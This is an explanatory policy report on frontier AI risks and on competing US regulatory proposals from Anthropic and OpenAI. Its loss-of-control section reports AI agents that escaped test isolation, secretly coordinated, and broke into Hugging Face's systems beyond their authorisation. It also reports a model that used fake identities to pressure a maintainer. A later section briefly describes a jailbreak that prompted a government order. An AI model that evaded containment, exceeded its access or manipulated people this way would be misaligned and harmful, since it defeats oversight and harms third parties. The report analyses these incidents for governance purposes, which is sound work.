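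Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the companies have not named the affected algorithms, but there is some independent confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, agreed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The findings are good evidence that AI can discover weaknesses that human experts have missed for years, but weak evidence about how much damage will follow, since defenders learned of the problem first and a replacement already exists.

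### Biological weapons

The biological danger is that a model might help someone without expert training make and spread a dangerous pathogen. Amodei and Hassabis both presented this as a danger that may come soon, and the research supports their caution. AI models can now provide a great deal of knowledge about laboratory work, but study results differ on how much that knowledge helps a beginner.

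*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) uses 322 questions to measure knowledge of practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%.

Other researchers tested whether people performed better with a model than without one. Anthropic described one such trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the technical report released with the model. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give an attacker real help. Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which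 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without.

The advantage shrank in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group that had only the internet, a difference too small to be meaningful.

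Of these studies, Hong and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing the danger, because an attacker has to do the work as well as describe it. But it does not show that the models were useless. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

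The disagreement is about how much of the difficulty is hands-on skill, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a step has gone wrong. If that is the main obstacle, good written advice helps a beginner little. It might help someone with laboratory training more, but none of these trials was designed to study that group.

All of these studies used models far weaker than those available in December 2026. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025, before any of the models in the British network test existed. Its reassuring result is therefore out of date, and the alarming results on written tasks probably understate how well current models would do. The biological claim remains less well supported than the cyber one. But a new pathogen cannot be patched like software, which is a reason to test for this danger before the evidence for it is as strong.

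### Loss of control

Amodei and Hassabis both described loss of control as a more distant danger than biological attacks. The evidence for loss of control is better in one respect, because an incident has already happened outside a laboratory.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been using hacking exercises to test the models' abilities. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the isolation and searched Hugging Face's private systems for the answers, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

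OpenAI published its full account a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An experimental model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were running as many separate agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone, but they found ways to leave messages for one another, shared what they had learned and divided up the work.

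OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded models for finding shortcuts. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages. The break-in did not improve their scores. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test. The intrusion continued after one agent's written reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

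Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company's security team had detected the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI was slower to react, although one of its teams had noticed some of the forbidden messages and internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant these were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in.

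OpenAI locked away the experimental model, delayed some of its training runs and isolated its tests more strictly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

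OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It fits the narrower definition of loss of control, because the models acted against their developer's intentions for days and the developer did not stop them. The harm to Hugging Face did not depend on why they did it. A sceptic could still call the incident an ordinary security failure, in which a company built a powerful hacking tool, removed its safeguards and kept it in an insecure container. That view has some merit, because the models were pursuing a test score and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power or to harm people. In that respect, the incident is far from the scenarios in which AI threatens humanity.

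In another case, Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, its Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

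These cases complicate the argument for government testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a company's test for dangerous abilities, and the Mythos 5 incident began during a government's test. Testers therefore need very secure facilities of their own, and the institute has since changed the security of its evaluations. A law that required testing only before public release would also not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

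### Automated AI research

Amodei wrote that AI systems already write most of the code at major AI companies. If these systems also take over more of the research, each generation of models could help build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Testers and legislators would then have less time to respond to each new model.

The most detailed evidence about this comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

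The estimate rests largely on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

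Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop may mean that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks with answers that a computer can easily check, and progress on messier work could be slower.

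METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, but it does not establish that the process will keep accelerating. However, according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

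Readers have to take much of this on trust. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work.

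Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors do the same. The redactions would also protect the company's commercial secrets. METR took no payment for the assessment and was free to say that redactions had occurred, which makes its conclusions more credible. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A government examiner with a legal right to the data would not run that risk and could see the secret evidence without publishing it.

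### How likely the leaders think a catastrophe is

None of this evidence gives a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Technology leaders have nevertheless offered their own estimates, usually when an interviewer asked.

| Leader | Date | Outcome | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | January 2023 | The worst case for advanced AI | "lights out for all of us" |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | Something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation | "somewhere between 10 and 25%" |
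| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI ending humanity | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" |
| Demis Hassabis | July 2025 | AI causing a catastrophe for humanity | "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | AI's effects in general | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" |

Musk and Amodei agree less than they seem to. Musk was talking about the end of humanity, while Amodei's phrase in 2025 was much broader and could include a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power, or a disaster that most people survived. Someone could accept Amodei's 25% and still think Musk's figure was far too high. Amodei's own two estimates are also hard to compare because he described the outcome differently each time, so they don't show that he had become more worried.

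The leaders also did not say what period their estimates covered. A 20% risk over five years is much more urgent than the same risk over a century. It is unclear what they assumed others would do. An estimate that assumes governments will do nothing should be higher than one that assumes they will pass sensible laws, and a legislator can use only the first to judge how much is at stake in the decision.

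These numbers are not based on any calculation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there are no comparable records for estimating the risk from advanced AI. Musk's figure is not an independent opinion, because he said that he was probably agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers' forecasts also vary widely. Hassabis declined to give a number, and his vaguer answer may be the most accurate one in the table. He wrote in 2026 that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen".

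## Dario Amodei: regulate AI models like aircraft

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the US government keep dangerous AI models off the market. Two days later, with no such law in place, the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and the company objected.

Amodei made his case in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic published a longer plan, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside it. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The framework, though, is milder than the essay and less like aircraft regulation.

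### The argument for binding rules

In the essay, Amodei argues that AI improves faster than legislatures can act. He says rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most serious risks, so it made sense to start by requiring companies to be open about their safety work. He believes the risks are now definite enough to test for, so governments should move on to binding rules.

Amodei expects AI to advance quickly because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. If the pattern holds for another year or two, he expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to pass a law, so by the time it regulates one generation of AI, a far more capable one might have arrived.

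His argument does not depend on that forecast. In the British network tests, AI models first beat a weakly defended range in April 2026, and by December they were beating the hardest one in every completed run. Congress had passed no frontier AI law in the three and a half years since Sam Altman first asked for one. The executive branch can move quickly, as the Commerce Department did when it acted against Fable 5 three days after the model's release. But the public debate and drafting that set limits on what officials may do are slow.

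Amodei gives two reasons why early rules might have failed. The first, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Using Anthropic's own safety policy as an example, he writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter little could easily consume "95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such problems are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy.

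The 95% figure illustrates a likely outcome and is not a measurement, and Amodei does not name a requirement that turned out to be pointless. SB 1047, the California bill he had mixed feelings about in 2024, is also evidence against part of his argument. Its list of critical harms roughly matches all the risks in Anthropic's 2026 framework except automated AI research, one of the four, so legislators had identified most of these dangers two years earlier.

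In 2024 it was much less clear which tests and safeguards would work. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason to reject a bill like SB 1047, which named the harms and let developers choose the tests.

Amodei expected transparency to provide the evidence for more precise laws. He points out that Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. But when he wrote, only California's was in force, and it had been for just over five months. The evidence he relies on most, Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of software flaws, came from Anthropic's own tests, which the company chose to announce. That disclosure was clearly useful, but the transparency laws did little to bring it about.

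The claim that the risks "are clearly here" is true of cyberattacks, but less clearly true of biological weapons and loss of control, which Amodei describes as still to come. This uncertainty is a reason to require testing, which can provide the missing information, but it is a bigger problem for a power to block models. To block a model fairly, officials also need to know which test results are bad enough to justify it, and there is no agreed threshold for most of these risks.

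### How far the aircraft comparison goes

Amodei compares AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or used badly. His main example of a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration. He would require frontier models to pass technical tests and audits, and would let the government block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards.

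In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends the comparison by pointing out that nobody would let Boeing publish an essay about its safety culture and then start boarding passengers. This is a good argument against leaving the decision to the manufacturer alone. But an aircraft test is more informative than an AI test. Engineers understand the loads on a wing, and bad weather isn't aimed at its weakest point, whereas people deliberately look for ways around an AI model's safeguards and may find one days after the model has passed every test. A regulator can also ground a faulty aircraft, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

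Amodei thinks the comparison with aircraft may not hold for long. He writes that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and would then need stricter rules than he proposes. He gives severe biological risks as an example, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. He does not say what the stricter rules would be or what evidence should trigger them.

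Some people who worry about AI more than Amodei does thought the essay was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that it had only "one throwaway line" on loss of control. In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted Soares and agreed that the essay was less frank than before about the biggest problems, though he thought its policies would help.

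### Which companies the framework covers

Anthropic (2026) proposes that the rules should apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| | Alder AI | Birch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train its largest model | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
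| Annual revenue from AI | $60 million | $300 million |
| Annual spending on AI research | $1.5 billion | $400 million |
| Covered? | Yes | No |

Both companies meet the computing test. Alder earns little, but the rules cover it because of its research spending. Birch earns five times as much as Alder but is not covered, because its revenue and spending are both below the limits. If Birch's revenue rose to $510 million, the rules would apply even if its model stayed the same.

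The financial thresholds therefore reflect a company's ability to afford the rules more than the danger of its models, and Birch's model could be as dangerous as Alder's. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

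The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's and New York's laws. thezvi worried that critics would see the lower number and panic without noticing the financial thresholds. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), argued that compulsory testing would impose heavy costs on small startups, universities and open-source developers but hardly affect Anthropic. The financial thresholds, however, exempt nearly all of these smaller developers. The argument is stronger for a company like Birch that is about to exceed the thresholds, since Anthropic already has the staff and procedures Birch would need to add. The broader charge of regulatory capture also applies to other leaders' proposals.

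### What developers would have to do

Each covered developer would publish a safety framework, name a senior officer responsible for it and certify every year that the company had followed it. Whenever the developer publicly released a significantly more capable model, or a similar model with much weaker safeguards, it would also have to publish a system card describing the tests and their results.

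The developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The report would estimate how much risk remained after the developer's safeguards. Anthropic says a reader of the public version should be able to reach a similar overall conclusion to someone with access to everything the developer knows. Developers could remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they would have to say what kind of information they had removed.

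Serious incidents would go to the government within 15 days, the same deadline as in California. Anthropic lists four kinds:

- someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or maliciously alters them;
- one of the catastrophic risks actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

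Anthropic's framework might not have required OpenAI to report its break-in at Hugging Face, which happened six weeks after the framework was published. Nobody stole OpenAI's model weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far from catastrophic. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents' secret messages and escape from isolation counted as deception that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot, and the rules should clearly require companies to report such incidents.

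### The independent evaluators

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and be able to ask questions about them. It would then publish a review, stating whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate. It could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the developer.

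Anthropic recognises that companies might engage in "evaluator shopping" by choosing the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay evaluators, and their staff might have to wait before taking jobs at AI companies.

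Random assignment of evaluators matters more than the ratings. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator in that position can lose its access if it is too critical. If a law required an evaluator but let the developer choose it, the developer could still replace a tough evaluator with a gentler one. Anthropic offers random assignment only as a possibility and admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Ideally, it would like a government agency to be able to do the same work.

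### When the government could act

Under Anthropic's main option for enforcement, an agency would read the companies' documents and the outside reviews and look for four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
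4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek to fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could seek to restrict models already in use. Fines for failing to test, publish a safety framework or report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, so a large developer could not treat them as a minor expense.

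Anthropic also proposes ways to stop the agency from abusing these powers. The agency might have to sue, and a judge would decide whether to impose the penalty. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could first get a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, a limit Anthropic calls "cabined discretion". It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court process.

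Limiting the agency's discretion would protect companies from a hostile official, but safety would then depend heavily on the evaluators. Suppose a developer and its evaluator both considered a model safe, but the agency's own scientists were sure it could help someone make a pathogen. If the paperwork was complete and the evaluator was qualified, the agency could do nothing. A lenient evaluator would therefore do more damage than if the agency could make its own judgement.

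The second half of the framework is about making society harder to attack. Anthropic wants companies that make DNA to order to check requests for dangerous sequences, and it wants governments to stockpile respirators for essential workers. It also wants the national cybersecurity agency to have enough funding to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as it does now, within seven days. These measures would help even if the danger came from a foreign or open-weight model beyond an American regulator's reach. Anthropic has no comparable plan for loss of control or automated research and says both need much more work.

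### Where the essay and the framework differ

Someone who had read only the essay would expect a stricter plan than the framework.

| | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | A qualified third party, either a government agency or an authorised private body | The developer, with an outside evaluator who examines the models and reviews the risk report |
| When | Before release | The developer publishes its results on release; nothing clearly requires an outside review first |
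| What happens to a dangerous model | The government can block or reverse its release | Legislators choose from a menu of powers and can start with lighter ones |

Suppose a company publishes a risk report in January and an evaluator reviews it in February. In March the company releases a much more capable model, with a system card describing the company's own tests. The next risk report is not due until July, so the public could be using the model for four months before that report appears, and longer before an outside evaluator reviews it. Under the same rules, an aircraft maker could start selling a new plane based on its own test results.

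Anthropic also repeatedly writes that the government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous models. Its list of options leaves room for a law that only fines companies afterwards, which would deter them without blocking any models. thezvi described Amodei's proposal as a licensing system with "prior restraint", meaning that a company would need permission before release. That overstates even the essay, in which Amodei calls for compulsory tests and a power to stop a release, and it does not fit the framework at all.

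He also objected that Anthropic's proposals "entirely ignore" models that a company develops and uses only internally. This is an exaggeration, because risk reports would have to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. But requiring a company to report a risk does not necessarily give the government power to stop it. The penalties apply to models a developer has "deployed", and the framework does not specify whether that includes internal use. Elsewhere, the document refers to models that a company "deploys internally", so a court could decide that the government's power covers them. If the court decided otherwise, a company could keep using a dangerous model for its own research after the government had barred it from public release.

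Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected more fundamentally that rules on deployment do not address the catastrophic risks. He argued that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. Even a broad reading of "deployed" would not answer his objection, because a developer would already have built the model by the time the agency could act.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

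At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a supposed jailbreak, although the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was behind the order. The technique essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

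The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one this broadly.

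#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

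Both grounds had problems. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. It was also doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but a Fable user receives only answers to requests, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

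The government could reply that foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. Access might then amount to a gradual transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. People can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States do not treat sharing that version as an export. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

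On June 18 several members of Congress wrote to the department with similar questions, asking who would decide when to restore access and whether other developers would receive the same letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

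#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Applying the same standard to everyone, the company wrote, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

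The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) found it funny that safety advocates had spent years asking for restrictions and then complained "Not like that!" when they got some. But Anthropic had set out its conditions before the order arrived. Two days earlier, Amodei's essay had called for protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the framework had described several. A person can want the government to have the power to restrict AI models and still object to its use without such protections.

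Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same flaws has some support, though it comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company had the most to gain from the result. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 both found the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic also reported that government testers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

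#### How the dispute ended

The department lifted its controls in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected users after the company addressed the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. DW reported that his letter listed commitments Anthropic had made, including a commitment to look for security risks and address them before they caused harm.

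Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the tests and a large amount of computing power.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might hesitate if the government could switch off its products at any time. Anthropic's promises are therefore weak evidence that it thought the order was justified.

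#### What Amodei's safeguards would have changed

The order bypassed nearly every protection in the framework. No judge approved it, and the department had published no standard that Fable had failed. Lutnick said afterwards that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which is too vague to test. There is no sign that the developers of other models with the same abilities received a similar order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so some people suspected that officials had singled it out. The public evidence does not prove that, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the order was secret and stated no standard.

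Amodei's safeguards might not have kept Fable available. thezvi pointed to the exception for imminent catastrophes, since officials had treated a minor jailbreak as an emergency. Officials might have used such an exception to get a temporary order just as quickly. They would have had to defend the order in court before it expired, but if the law gave them 30 days to do so, Fable could have been offline for longer than it was.

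Limiting the agency's discretion might have caused the opposite problem. The Amazon report was neither Anthropic's own risk assessment nor an official independent evaluation, so it would not have counted as one of the four violations. That would have been good for Fable if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. But if Amazon's researchers had discovered an easy way to make the model attack power stations, the agency would have had to wait for an evaluator to confirm it. A workable law would need a fast way to consider new evidence from outsiders and a clear standard for how serious that evidence must be.

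Days after Trump's June 2 executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety. That left outsiders with less evidence for judging whether a decision to block a model was reasonable.

### What Amodei added in November

Amodei published another essay on the subject on November 30, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting technology companies to regulate themselves and set out five principles for legislation. Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

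A week later he listed the measures in a post on X, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He still wanted internal risk assessments and mandatory tests and audits. He called for slowing development when safety problems arose, which 凤凰网 interpreted as rules that would let companies delay or stop the release of a model posing a major safety risk. He also proposed placing evaluators inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build their successors.

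These additions partly answer the objection about internal use. An evaluator inside the company could examine a model long before its release, and a waiting period could slow research that never led to a public product. But someone would still need the power to act on any danger the evaluator found, and the translated post does not specify who would enforce the waiting periods or how long they would last.

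Amodei also had to explain a leaked Anthropic draft of federal legislation. The June framework had called for any federal override of state laws to be narrow. Amodei conceded that the draft's override was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He denied that the company had retreated from strict regulation and said that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

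## Sam Altman and OpenAI: compulsory tests without power to block release

A week before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. Companies would have to submit their most capable models for government testing but could release them regardless of the results.

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is dated June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. In it, OpenAI argues that democratic governments must set the rules for frontier AI because private companies should not make such decisions alone. It names much the same dangers as Anthropic does, but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to biological ones. OpenAI gives the most attention to automated AI research, which it thinks may become the most important safety issue of the next ten years.

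### How the tests would work

OpenAI would give the main role in testing to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with developers. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire specialists quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI would examine a model's dangerous abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the remaining risk in the finished product.

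CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The law would also set a time limit for each evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest how long it should be.

| Outcome | What the developer must do | Can it release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI finds no serious problem | Publish the findings | Yes |
| CAISI recommends changes and the developer makes them | Publish the findings and its response | Yes |
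| CAISI recommends changes and the developer refuses | Publish the findings and its response | Yes |
| CAISI misses the deadline | Meet its other legal duties | Yes, without penalty |

A developer that ignored a warning might still be penalized later, because the blueprint would separately require companies to put appropriate safeguards in place, with "enforceable consequences" for those that did not. But OpenAI does not say what the consequences would be or who would impose them. Unlike SB 1047, the blueprint would not forbid the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

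### Audits, liability and state laws

Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had followed the law and their own safety frameworks. Separately, CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine what pre-release tests can miss, including a company's security, the models it uses only internally and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. There is no agreed way to measure that progress, so CAISI would develop methods with developers, academics and security agencies.

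OpenAI says the law should hold companies accountable for severe harms and should not offer "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections.

OpenAI calls its approach to state laws "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules first and Congress then copies the ones that several states have adopted. The blueprint would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and override state laws dealing with "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other matters, such as children's use of AI and the environmental effects of data centres.

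### The argument against a veto

OpenAI opposes a government veto over releases partly because it favors what it calls iterative deployment, releasing AI in steps and learning from how people use each version. A company that needed approval for every update might release fewer of them and discover problems later. OpenAI also wants developers to remain responsible for their decisions. This has some merit, because if the government could block releases, a company whose model caused harm could point out that the government had approved it. Finally, OpenAI wants many outside experts to test models and does not want "a single institutional gatekeeper".

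The last point is a better argument for having several testers than for denying an agency a veto, since the agency could consult many experts and still make the final decision. The argument from gradual release is stronger, but only for harms that a developer can notice and repair. A developer can tighten a safeguard that lets through too many requests for phishing emails, but fixing a model after it has helped someone release a new pathogen would not undo the harm.

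The policy analyst Dean W. Ball found the proposal reasonable. He thought having a civilian agency run mostly unclassified tests was the way to keep testing from turning into licensing. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quoted Ball and was also pleasantly surprised by the plan, but asked what should happen if a test came back "flashing red". He expected the security agencies and the White House to act in that case, whether or not a law authorised them to.

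The order against Fable 5 came ten days after the blueprint's date and fits that prediction fairly well. CAISI had no veto, so the Commerce Department used export controls with no published standard. Denying CAISI the power to block a model may therefore leave the decision to officials who know less about the model and face fewer legal limits, rather than to the developer. OpenAI could reply that an agency with an explicit veto would use it far more often, and the evidence from 2026 cannot rule that out.

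### What Altman told Congress

Altman spent the first week of June in Washington. He planned to argue against requiring government approval for new models and to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026). OpenAI wanted the department to add scientists specialising in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Altman's meetings included one with House Speaker Mike Johnson.

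The blueprint would make government testing compulsory, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, described the visit as an effort to keep it voluntary. The proposal falls between the licences Altman requested in 2023 and his 2025 warning that approval requirements would be disastrous.

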